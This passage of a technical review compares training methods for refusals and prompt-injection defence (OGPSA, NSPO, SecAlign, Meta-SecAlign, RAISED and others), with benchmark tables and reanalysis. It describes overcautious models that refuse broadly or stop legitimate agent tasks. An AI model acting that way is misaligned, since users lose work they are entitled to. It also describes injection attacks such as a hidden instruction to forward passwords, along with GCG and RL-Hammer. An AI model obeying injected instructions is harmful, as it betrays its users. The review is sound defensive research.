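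The constraint removes only two directions from a space of about 7 billion dimensions. A random gradient would have almost no component along either, so OGPSA can make a difference only if safety gradients overlap with the reference gradients far more than they would by chance. Sun and colleagues leave measurements of gradient conflict to future work, so the size of this overlap is unknown.

### Results after supervised fine-tuning

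The main tests used versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that their developers had already trained to follow instructions. Sun and colleagues took 10,000 harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and had GPT-4o mini write refusals. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to reproduce those refusals.

The table gives some of the results for Qwen. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, SimpleQA asks short factual questions, and AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately altered text. StrongReject measures how well a model resists harmful requests disguised with two jailbreak methods. The WildChat score is the share of toxic prompts from real users that the model refused. Replay added 10,000 UltraFeedback examples to the training, and weight averaging took the average of the original and fine-tuned weights.

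| Version | IFEval | SimpleQA | AdvGLUE | StrongReject | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.33% | 3.33% | 77.55% | 44.83% | 16.00% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.30% | 0.79% | 69.48% | 90.48% | 64.20% |
| With OGPSA | 63.03% | 3.61% | 69.72% | 87.37% | 57.60% |
| With GPM | 61.92% | 1.06% | 68.81% | 86.66% | 61.60% |
| With replay | 53.42% | 3.47% | 75.35% | 70.38% | 26.60% |
| With weight averaging | 61.74% | 2.24% | 73.82% | 66.65% | 45.60% |

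OGPSA recovered most of the points lost on IFEval and all of those lost on SimpleQA, but it did about three points worse on StrongReject and seven points worse on WildChat. It recovered almost none of the eight points lost on AdvGLUE.

Weight averaging is a useful control because it shows how much utility a developer could keep simply by changing the model less. OGPSA did better than averaging on IFEval, SimpleQA and both safety tests, so weaker safety training can't fully explain its benefit. Averaging preserved performance on AdvGLUE better.

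Replay was a poor baseline. UltraFeedback was not a sample of Qwen's own earlier training data, so adding it could change the model's existing behavior as well as preserve it. IFEval scores fell further with replay than with plain fine-tuning, and accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 34.18% to 23.57%. Sun and colleagues tried only one mixture, with equal numbers of safety and general examples. A smaller share of better general data might have protected utility while weakening the safety training less.

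Training only small adapters did not reduce the loss of capability either. The IFEval score fell to 51.39% and the SimpleQA score to 0.67%, both lower than after full fine-tuning. But the adapters used a learning rate a hundred times higher, so this comparison is weak evidence about adapters in general.

I-GCG, a jailbreak attack that automatically searches for text that makes a model comply, succeeded less often against models trained with OGPSA than against those trained without it. It succeeded in 82% of attempts against the original Qwen, 32% after fine-tuning without OGPSA and 26% after fine-tuning with it. After DPO, the rates were 54% without OGPSA and 24% with it.

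These experiments barely measure excessive refusal, one of the most obvious forms of alignment tax. A model that refused every request would get full marks on all four safety tests. One of them, XSTest, checks for excessive refusal with safe requests that sound dangerous, but Sun and colleagues used only its unsafe requests.

### Testing the average gain

Sun and colleagues summarise their results with an "Avg. Gain", the average relative change over ten benchmarks. It was 33.91% for plain fine-tuning of Qwen and 39.06% with OGPSA. On SimpleQA, for example, the change was $(0.79 - 3.33)/3.33 = -76.3\%$ with plain fine-tuning and $(3.61 - 3.33)/3.33 = +8.4\%$ with OGPSA. The next table shows all ten changes, recalculated from the published scores. The last row is a new calculation, not taken from the paper.

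| Benchmark | Fine-tuned | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | +32.8% | +33.6% |
| WildChat | +301.3% | +260.0% |
| Stereotype | +3.4% | +3.4% |
| StrongReject | +101.8% | +94.9% |
| SimpleQA | −76.3% | +8.4% |
| GPQA | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| MMLU | −2.0% | −0.4% |
| IFEval | −10.9% | −2.0% |
| HHH | −0.5% | +1.4% |
| AdvGLUE | −10.4% | −10.1% |
| Average of all ten | +33.9% | +39.1% |
| Average without SimpleQA | +46.2% | +42.5% |

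Without SimpleQA, plain fine-tuning has a higher average than OGPSA, and so does GPM, at 43.8%. OGPSA's lead therefore depends entirely on a difference of less than three percentage points on SimpleQA, where the original model scored 3.33%.

Dropping SimpleQA isn't obviously fair either, since losing three-quarters of the correct answers on a factual test matters. More fundamentally, relative changes give the most weight to benchmarks with low starting scores. WildChat, which started at 16%, contributes 30 of the 33.9 points for plain fine-tuning. If we average the changes in percentage points instead, OGPSA leads by only 10.2 to 9.9.

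The same recalculation for both models and all three kinds of training gives mixed results. "SFT" is supervised fine-tuning, and "SFT, then DPO" applies the two methods in that order.

| Model and training | Plain, all ten | OGPSA, all ten | Plain, without SimpleQA | OGPSA, without SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT | 33.9% | 39.1% | 46.2% | 42.5% |
| Qwen, DPO | 16.7% | 31.4% | 24.4% | 34.9% |
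| Qwen, SFT, then DPO | 34.0% | 42.7% | 47.1% | 48.5% |
| Llama, SFT | 20.2% | 31.5% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Llama, DPO | 4.5% | 24.9% | 14.7% | 21.0% |
| Llama, SFT, then DPO | 19.7% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 28.6% |

The abstract highlights the two rows that combine SFT and DPO. When SimpleQA is excluded, OGPSA's lead almost disappears for Qwen and reverses for Llama. The evidence is better for DPO alone, where OGPSA leads on both models with or without SimpleQA. With DPO alone, OGPSA also made Qwen safer, raising StrongReject from 63.60% to 72.64%. The steepest-descent proposition can't explain this, because projection reduces first-order progress on the safety loss. On Llama, OGPSA lowered StrongReject from 97.66% to 85.89%.

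Sun and colleagues recommend reading the average together with the individual scores, but they give no error bars for either, so small differences may be noise. The main OGPSA result for Qwen also seems to combine two runs. Its SimpleQA score matches a run with 200 examples per reference set, while its scores on StrongReject and HHH, a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, match a run with 150. Using the 200-example run throughout would lower the average gain by only about 0.3 points.

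### Refreshing and choosing the reference gradients

OGPSA works only if the training program recomputes the reference gradients. The table shows variations on supervised fine-tuning of Qwen. The versions with a refresh interval use both reference sets, and those with other reference data use a single direction.

| Version | SimpleQA | IFEval | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.79% | 57.30% | 90.48% |
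| Never refreshed | 1.02% | 58.04% | 89.04% |
| Refreshed every 30 steps | 3.61% | 63.03% | 87.43% |
| Refreshed every 5 steps | 3.68% | 61.92% | 89.76% |
| Helpfulness data only | 1.16% | 58.04% | 91.60% |
| Truthfulness data only | 3.70% | 62.85% | 86.09% |
| Both sets mixed into one gradient | 3.49% | 63.40% | 88.60% |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) only | 3.44% | 60.63% | 91.23% |

Reference gradients measured once, before training, gave almost no protection. This agrees with the earlier finding by Peng and colleagues that the loss gradient of a well-trained model carries little information about later forgetting. Refreshing the gradients every 30 steps was enough. Three passes through 10,000 examples in batches of 128 take about 235 steps, so the gradients were computed only eight times.

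Refreshing more often made a bigger difference with DPO. The StrongReject score was 80.59% with a refresh every two steps, 72.64% with one every five and 65.04% with one every ten. But refreshing every two steps lowered the IFEval score from 63.40% to 59.89%.

Sun and colleagues argue that separate directions for helpfulness and truthfulness protect a broader range of abilities. Their DPO results support this slightly, since IFEval scores were 63.40% with two directions and at most 62.48% with any single direction. In supervised fine-tuning, truthfulness data alone worked about as well as both sets together.

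They also recommend choosing reference data to match the abilities a developer wants to keep, but the data and the abilities it protects seem only loosely related. Truthfulness data protected instruction following better than helpfulness data did, and maths problems protected SimpleQA performance almost as well as truthfulness data did. These reference sets may share something more general, such as giving a definite answer instead of declining. The safety examples all call for refusals, and Palit and colleagues found that concentrated new answers shift a model's representations in one common direction. OGPSA might work by removing part of such a shift, though nobody has tested this explanation.

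The amount of reference data made little difference. With 50 examples per set instead of 200, the model scored 3.35% on SimpleQA and 61.74% on IFEval after supervised fine-tuning.

Training took 1 hour 49 minutes without OGPSA, 2 hours 56 minutes with it and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay. OGPSA added 61% to the training time but only 11% to the amount of text processed. Most of the extra time probably went into projecting and moving very large gradient vectors.

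### Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization

Niu and colleagues apply the idea behind GPM, preserving each layer's response to old inputs, to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers. Their starting point is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each harmful prompt, the model writes several answers and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier with 12 billion weights, rewards the safe ones. The program then compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

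$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more probable and the others less probable. If two of four answers earn a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0, $\hat{A}_i$ is +1 for the first two and −1 for the other two.

Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization (NSPO) changes the resulting weight updates as follows:

1. Before training, run 1,000 harmless examples from general, maths and coding datasets through the model. Record the inputs that each layer receives and store them as the columns of a matrix $K$.
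2. Find the eigenvectors of $KK^{\top}$. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the stored inputs along that direction.
3. Keep only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.0005, and use them as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$.
4. During safety training, replace each layer's gradient $G$ with $G\hat U\hat U^{\top}$.

As in GPM, if the kept directions are exactly perpendicular to the stored inputs, an update of any size leaves the layer's outputs on those inputs unchanged. In practice, this holds only approximately. The reference data contain far more tokens (words or pieces of words) than a layer has input dimensions, so the stored inputs usually have at least a small component in every direction. An exact rule would then prevent all learning, and the threshold of 0.0005 makes learning possible by treating small components as zero. The protection covers only the stored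 inputs, and it extends through the whole network only if parameters outside the projected matrices, such as normalisation scales, also stay fixed.

Niu and colleagues also prove that a small enough projected step cannot make the safety objective worse, for the same reason as in OGD. However, the projected gradient can be zero, so the theorem does not rule out a model that learns nothing.

NSPO drops GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. Niu and colleagues argue that it pulls the model back towards unsafe answers. In their ablation, GRPO without the penalty made the models safe but considerably reduced their general abilities. Adding the penalty restored those abilities but weakened safety, while NSPO largely preserved both. All three versions used the same kind of reinforcement learning, so this is good evidence that the projection itself helped.

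### Safety and utility with NSPO

The first three tests in the table measure the share of harmful responses, so lower is better. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older model.

| Test | Llama, original | Llama, NSPO | Qwen, original | Qwen, NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.50% | 0.18% | 13.83% | 0.50% |
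| SORRY-Bench | 34.15% | 16.81% | 41.88% | 19.54% |
| ALERT | 3.81% | 1.00% | 8.62% | 0.81% |
| GSM8K | 75.44% | 76.42% | 81.65% | 81.96% |
| MATH | 27.55% | 27.10% | 74.80% | 75.05% |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.37% | 13.43% | 24.07% | 24.05% |
| AlpacaEval | 96.15% | 93.23% | 94.35% | 94.33% |

NSPO made Qwen much safer with almost no measurable loss of utility, and Llama lost about three points on AlpacaEval. BFPO, a method that trains on human judgements of both safety and helpfulness, kept slightly more utility on several tests but left Qwen much less safe than NSPO did, with a harmful answer rate of 11.33% on HarmBench. Some of NSPO's reference data came from GSM8K, so that benchmark is a weak test of whether NSPO preserves performance on other tasks.

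There was still a trade-off between safety and utility. When Niu and colleagues raised the number of reference examples from 500 to 2,000, utility improved but safety got worse, because more stored inputs leave fewer directions free for safety updates. Lowering the eigenvalue threshold had the same effect. They therefore had to balance safety against utility, as a developer does when setting the strength of a penalty.

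NSPO used about 11,000 safety examples, 40% of PKU-SafeRLHF, while the competing methods used the full dataset. Niu and colleagues present this as data efficiency, but using the full dataset made almost no difference to NSPO's results, so the competing methods might also have done as well with less data.

The projection added little computation. Each training step took 4% to 8% longer than with unconstrained GRPO, but was about a fifth faster than with standard GRPO, which has to calculate the penalty.

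### What each method protects

OGPSA protects the average loss on each reference set, while NSPO protects each layer's output on the reference examples. Suppose an update raises the loss on one truthfulness question by 0.3 and lowers it on another by 0.3. The average stays the same, so OGPSA allows the update. NSPO is designed to prevent both changes, including the improvement.

OGPSA leaves the model more freedom to learn, but its reference gradients soon go out of date. NSPO can use the same projection throughout training because the inputs to each layer stay roughly constant as long as the protection works. However, NSPO removes many more directions from the gradient. Harmful requests share much of their vocabulary and grammar with harmless ones, so safety training may need to change a layer's response along directions that NSPO protects.

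The published results don't show whether NSPO or OGPSA works better. Both groups used Qwen2.5 7B, but with different kinds of training and mostly different benchmarks. The closest comparison is Sun and colleagues' test of GPM, which works much like NSPO. GPM preserved IFEval scores almost as well as OGPSA but did little to preserve SimpleQA scores. NSPO might do better than GPM because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers rather than on refusals written by another model.

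The largest models in these experiments had 8 billion weights, and all the results come from the groups that designed the methods. Sun and colleagues also tested smaller versions of Qwen. In the version with 3 billion weights, supervised fine-tuning lowered the IFEval score from 54.71% to 51.39%, while the score was 53.97% with OGPSA. They leave tests on larger models to future work.

Storage should not prevent tests of these methods on larger models. OGPSA keeps two vectors, each with one number per weight, or 14 billion numbers in total for a model with 7 billion weights. NSPO keeps a square matrix for each protected layer and can leave most of these matrices in ordinary memory until it uses them. It is less certain that two reference gradients would still protect a broad range of abilities in a much larger model.

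### Safety lost in later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also damage safety that a model learned earlier, even when the new data are harmless. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked which training examples do the most damage. For each example in Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers, they computed the length of the gradient at the original weights. They fine-tuned models on different selections of 3,000 examples. The table shows how often harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark succeeded afterwards.

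| Examples used for fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, such as classification, whereas the models had learned to answer at length. Training on these examples also moved the models' outputs closer to those of the original pre-trained models, which had received no safety training. Bach and colleagues suggest that training on them reverses some of the changes that safety training made.

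Larger gradients could also do more damage by causing larger steps. Bach and colleagues tested this by clipping, which shortens gradients above a fixed length. Over a sequence of four fine-tuning tasks, clipping reduced the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5 only from 36.7% to 31.2%. They conclude that the type of example matters, not just the size of its gradient. But they trained with a version of Adam, which already divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so clipping may have had little effect on the steps.

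Their remedy leaves out the examples that do the most damage. For each batch, the program discards examples with unusually high or low losses, computes the gradient for each remaining example, and trains on only a fifth of the batch, choosing the examples whose gradients are closest to the median length. In the four-task sequence, this gave the following average attack success rates.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
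|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random fifth of each batch | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty on changed outputs | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate adapter directions for each task (O-LoRA) | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Part of the benefit comes from training on less data, since training on a random fifth of each batch also reduced the damage. Selecting by gradient length helped further on all three models. But the results varied widely between stages of training, and the advantage over O-LoRA on Qwen3 was small. Performance on the new tasks was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama and somewhat better on the two Qwen models.

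Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety even better. On Llama, the attack success rate fell from 18.3% to 13.3%, but average task performance also fell, from 46.4% to 44.5%. This method increases computation by 51% because it needs a separate gradient for each example.

A developer could also reverse the roles in OGPSA by using harmful requests and refusals as the reference data while training on a new task. This would require a set of safety examples for every later round of fine-tuning, whereas the selection method needs only the new task's data.

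## Training language models to resist prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that a language model reads while it works for someone else. For example, a user asks a model to summarise their email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but here the user's request is harmless, so the model should carry it out and ignore the attacker's instruction. The danger is greatest for agents, models that use tools such as web browsers and email accounts, because they can act on the instruction.

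### How SecAlign trains a model

SecAlign, a well-known defence, relies on the surrounding software to label the user's instructions as trusted and outside data as untrusted. It then trains the model to follow only the trusted instructions:

1. Take an instruction and its data from a public dataset, such as a request for a recipe with the data "Omelette".
2. Insert an unrelated instruction into the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga.
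3. Pair a desirable answer, the omelette recipe, with an undesirable one about yoga.
4. Train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Let $r_w$ be the change in the log-probability of the desirable answer since training began, and $r_l$ the change for the undesirable one. The DPO loss is

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta(r_w - r_l)}\right),$$

where β is a positive constant. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.

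The original tests of SecAlign found almost no loss of utility. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and on more tasks. The table includes results for the paper's repaired version, also called Meta-SecAlign. AgentDojo tests tool use, WASP tests web browsing, and SEP tests whether a model keeps instructions and data apart. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

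| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.3% | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (following instructions) | 44.2% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| SEP, utility | 62.1% | 51.6% | 60.4% |
| WASP, utility | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| AgentDojo, utility | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| SEP, attack success | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |

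SecAlign barely affected the model's general knowledge but almost eliminated its ability to use tools. The model's perfect security score on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that it resists prompt injection, because an agent that rarely acts will rarely carry out an attacker's instructions. On a model with 8 billion weights, SecAlign reduced utility by seven points on SEP and by less than a point on each of five other tests.

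### Two repairs to the training data

Chen and colleagues traced much of the damage to the position of the injected instructions. SecAlign always put them at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. In AgentDojo, a system message with general instructions comes first and the user's request comes last. A model trained this way gave an empty answer when a user asked it to read a file and adjust a rent payment.

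Their first fix puts the injection at the beginning of the data in 45% of the training examples and at the end in another 45%. In the remaining 10%, the injection imitates a finished answer followed by a new instruction, an attack that works only at the end of the data.

The second fix changes the answers used for training. SecAlign took them from a dataset written by an older model, text-davinci-003, so training also shifted the model being trained towards the older model's style. Meta-SecAlign instead uses answers that the undefended model writes itself. The model generates the desirable answer from the input without the injection and the undesirable one from the injected instruction alone, so it doesn't need to be able to resist attacks beforehand.

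| Author of the training answers | Injection position | AgentDojo utility | WASP utility | GPQA | SEP attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model (SecAlign) | End | 6.2% | 45.9% | 46.0% | 12.4% |
| Model itself | End | 15.5% | 48.6% | 38.9% | 4.0% |
| Older model | Varied | 15.5% | 48.6% | 50.5% | 3.4% |
| Model itself (Meta-SecAlign) | Varied | 84.5% | 59.5% | 48.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5 | Varied | 57.7% | 59.5% | 49.5% | 36.2% |

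Neither repair alone does much for performance on agent tasks, but the two together restore it. Using the model's own answers without varying the position even lowered the score on GPQA, the test of graduate-level science. Using answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, preserved most of the utility but left the trained model much easier to attack, so the benefit of self-written answers does not come only from their quality.

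The 84.5% on AgentDojo overstates what the repairs achieved. The undefended Llama scored only 59.8%, and it often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck repeating calls. Training happened to fix these failures, for reasons Chen and colleagues could not identify. On three other models, Meta-SecAlign lowered AgentDojo utility by one or two points.

Meta-SecAlign also remains vulnerable to stronger attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to search for text that makes an injection work, succeeded in 47.1% of attempts on the 70B model.

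### A wrong rule that survived the repairs

Shilov, Yang and colleagues reported in *Heads of Security* (October 2026) that Meta-SecAlign still fails in situations its training data did not cover. They gave the 70B model questions preceded by worked examples, a common way to show a model what kind of answer to give. All the text in these tests was trusted. The last column shows their own defence, Heads of Security (HoS).

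| Test | Worked examples | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | HoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0 | 93.0% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| GSM8K | 1 | 93.7% | 2.0% | 93.2% |
| GSM8K | 8 | 95.7% | 68.0% | 95.7% |
| MMLU | 0 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | 5 | 82.8% | 28.4% | 82.4% |

The model could still do the maths, but it often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question. It had learned a wrong rule about which instruction to follow. This is not forgetting in the strict sense, because the ability returns as soon as the examples are removed.

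Meta-SecAlign made the same kind of error in conversations. Shilov and colleagues built 100 three-turn conversations. Each turn had its own instruction, and one turn also contained untrusted data. The undefended Llama followed between 97% and 100% of the instructions. When the data came in the first turn, Meta-SecAlign followed only 71% of the instructions in the second turn and 82% in the third, although those turns were entirely trusted. When the data came in the second turn, it followed 43% of that turn's instructions. Sometimes it treated a later instruction as data for an earlier one. In one conversation, after working on a Thai recipe, it replied to an unrelated question with "Now, let's get back to cooking".

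The training examples make it easy for a model to learn to follow the first instruction and treat everything after it as data. Because the injection's position within the data varied, ignoring the last sentence no longer always worked. But the user's instruction still came before the injected one in every example, so following only the first instruction was always correct.

The size of the failure depends on how the test presents the examples. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with five worked examples, Shilov and colleagues measured a score of 16.1% for Meta-SecAlign, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported 67.6% for the same model. The two groups also reported different scores for the undefended model, 56.3% and 67.7% respectively, so they evidently ran the test differently.

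### Training only attention gates

HoS uses the same kind of preference training but leaves all the original weights unchanged. It adds gates to the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. If a head gives token $j$ a share $a_j$ of its attention, the gated share is

$$\tilde a_j = \frac{s_j\,a_j}{\sum_k s_k\,a_k},$$

where $s_j$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an injected instruction, and the gates are 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text. The request's share rises from 50% to about 91%, and the injection's share falls to about 9%. Other heads can learn different gates, so the model can still read the data.

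A gate depends on whether text is trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format, but not on its position, so the gates cannot directly encode a rule such as "ignore later instructions" within trusted text. HoS trains 46,080 numbers on the 70B model, compared with 349 million for Meta-SecAlign. Because both methods used the same training data, the comparison suggests that limiting what can change kept the model from learning the wrong rule. Shilov and colleagues add that more varied data, including longer conversations, might also fix Meta-SecAlign.

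HoS also withstood RL-Hammer, in which a second model learns by trial and error to write injections. The best version of this attack succeeded in 82% of attempts against Meta-SecAlign and 1% against HoS. But HoS lowered utility on AgentDyn, a set of longer agent tasks, from 33.7% to 18.3%, whereas Meta-SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. Some AgentDyn tasks require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from outside sources, and HoS may make this harder by reducing attention to untrusted text.

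### Measuring drift on harmless questions

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, October 2026) measured how far injection training changes a model's behaviour when there is no attack. The researchers used 500 general-knowledge, science and maths questions that Gemma 4 12B already answered correctly. They fed the original model's answers through each trained version and compared the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

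With the same 5,000 training cases, the average divergence from the original model was 0.044 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.029 after DPO and 0.001 after self-distillation, the method that RAISED uses. Doubling the number of cases increased the divergence to 0.061, 0.037 and 0.0016. Self-distillation has an advantage in this comparison because it directly minimises divergence from the original model, though on different inputs. Dhouib and colleagues also acknowledge that the measurements don't prove that divergence causes the loss of utility.

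Self-distillation trains the model to give the same next-token probabilities with an injection as the original model gives without one:

$$L = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h_i')\big).$$

Here $q_i$ is the original model's prediction from the clean text, $p_\theta$ is the current model's prediction, and $h_i'$ is either the clean text or that text with an injection added. FARE uses a similar target to harden CLIP.

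DPO gives no such protection and can make the desirable answer less probable. Suppose the gradients of the log-probabilities of the desirable and undesirable answers are $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$. DPO moves the weights along the first gradient minus the second, $(-1, -1)$. With a step size of 0.1, the log-probability of the desirable answer falls by 0.1 and that of the undesirable answer by 0.3. The gap between them widens, so the DPO loss falls even though the desirable answer has become less probable.

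### Agents that stop before the task is finished

Dhouib and colleagues also found that a defended model had learned a wrong rule about tool use. For example, a user asks an agent to change a password, and a tool replies that it has emailed a verification code. The original model reads the code in the inbox and finishes the task, but the defended model asks the user for the code. Instructions in outside data were nearly always attacks during training, so the model became reluctant to act on legitimate guidance in such data.

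The original Gemma and the version trained with RAISED both completed seven such tasks. A version trained with the Meta-SecAlign recipe completed three of them, and one trained with supervised fine-tuning completed none. Dhouib and colleagues chose these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the results don't show how common it is.

To counter this rule, RAISED has the model write its own training tasks, many of which require acting on something in a tool's output. The next table separates the effect of these tasks from the effect of self-distillation. The public data consist of existing tool-use conversations with injections added.

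| Training data | Method | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undefended | 84.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Public | Supervised fine-tuning | 73.2% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| Public | DPO | 79.1% | 48.6% | 2.3% |
| Public | Self-distillation | 80.1% | 55.5% | 2.1% |
| Self-written | DPO | 82.2% | 55.6% | 1.6% |
| Self-written | Self-distillation (RAISED) | 83.5% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

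Compared with DPO on public data, changing the data or the method raised AgentDyn utility by about seven points. When Dhouib and colleagues let the model write tasks without steering it towards tool guidance, AgentDyn utility with self-distillation fell from 60.0% to 56.7%, close to the result with public data. This suggests the content of the tasks mattered more than who wrote them, although the difference is not much larger than the variation between runs. All these tests used fixed attacks. An attempt to test RAISED against attacks that adapt to the model mostly failed because the attacking program made no progress.

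Longer training can produce losses that look like forgetting but may not be. When Dhouib and colleagues doubled the Meta-SecAlign training of another model, Nemotron 3 Nano, its score on MBPP, a test of short Python programs, fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. Its score on HumanEval, another Python test, stayed at about 86%. The model could evidently still write Python, so the format of the MBPP questions may have triggered some other rule. Its MMLU score also fell, from 48.3% to 42.8%, which could be ordinary forgetting.

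### Learning new injections in sequence

Attackers keep inventing new kinds of injection, so a defended model may need repeated updates. In *COPA*, Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026) trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on nine kinds of injection, one after another. They used the reinforcement learning method GRPO, with a judge that rewards safe answers, and replayed up to 60 stored examples from earlier attacks. Forgetting here means losing an earlier defence rather than performance on ordinary tasks.

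COPA more often replays examples the model handles badly. For each example, it computes a margin $m$, the log-probability of the safe answer minus that of the unsafe one, and then samples examples with probability proportional to $e^{-m/\eta}$. With $\eta = 1$, an example with a margin of −1 is about 20 times as likely to be replayed as one with a margin of 2.

| Version | Attack success | Backward transfer, in points |
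|---|---|---|
| COPA | 3.5% | +2.8 |
| Replay chosen at random | 16.3% | +0.3 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | 33.5% | −23.1 |

Random replay prevented forgetting on average, so the weighting must have helped mainly in some other way, perhaps by giving hard examples more training. Replay did not prevent forgetting with DPO. Sood and colleagues suggest that GRPO did better because it trains on the model's current answers, whereas DPO uses fixed ones. They did not report results without replay.

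COPA's effect on utility is uncertain. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions rose from 33.2% before training to 34.0% after. But the same undefended model scored 72.0% on MMLU and 46.5% on MMLU-Pro in the *Meta-SecAlign* experiments, so COPA's test may have been too poor to detect a loss.

### Adding input vectors that can be removed

*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that avoids forgetting by leaving the model's weights unchanged. The defence places five trained vectors before the input, which the model processes like the numerical representations of words. Training adjusts only these vectors, about 20,000 numbers in total, so that the model still gives its usual answer when the data contain an injection. Half of the training examples contain no injection, which helps preserve normal behaviour.

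The table shows results without and with the vectors. Utility is the share of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons that the model won against an older GPT-4 model.

| Model | Utility | Success of hand-written attacks | Success of GCG attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.5% → 27.0% | 51.4% → 0.5% | 94.7% → 37.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1% → 28.5% | 69.2% → 0.5% | 96.2% → 24.6% |
| Falcon3 7B | 30.7% → 29.2% | 84.6% → 4.8% | 94.2% → 59.4% |
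| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.7% → 34.2% | 93.3% → 1.0% | 95.7% → 73.6% |

A developer who omits the vectors gets the original model, so any loss of utility affects only the uses that need protection. With the vectors, the model could still follow a wrong rule. Chen and colleagues measured utility on instruction-following tests but not on agent tasks, where SecAlign reduced utility most. The vectors also protected agents unevenly. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks on tool use, they cut the attack success rate from 33.0% to 0.6% on Llama 3.1 but only from 23.5% to 15.8% on Qwen.

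### Reference data for a gradient constraint

None of these five papers trains a model with the kind of gradient constraint that Sun and colleagues used for refusals. Dhouib and colleagues use gradients only to explain how DPO can lower the probability of a desirable answer. In their example, a constraint protecting the desirable answer would change the weight update from $(-0.1, -0.1)$ to $(0, -0.1)$. The desirable answer would then keep its probability to first order, and the undesirable one would still become less likely.

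A constraint could prevent the model from learning a wrong rule only if the reference data included situations where the rule gives wrong answers. Suppose the gradient of the injection-training loss is $(1, -2)$, the gradient on single questions is $(3, 1)$ and the gradient on conversations with several instructions is $(1, 2)$. The inner product of the injection-training and single-question gradients is 1, so a constraint based only on single questions would allow the update. The inner product of the injection-training and conversation gradients is −3, so a step of 0.1 would raise the conversation loss by 0.3. Adding conversations to the reference data would change the update to $(1.6, -0.8)$, which removes that increase.

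Meta-SecAlign's results suggest that this problem would arise in practice. The model's accuracy on maths questions without worked examples fell by less than a point, so a constraint based on those questions would probably have corrected little while the model learned to answer the wrong question in longer prompts.

As with OGPSA, the training program would also have to keep recomputing the reference gradient, which would be small until the wrong rule began to form. A developer with such conversations could also add them to the training data, as RAISED does with tasks that require acting on tool guidance.
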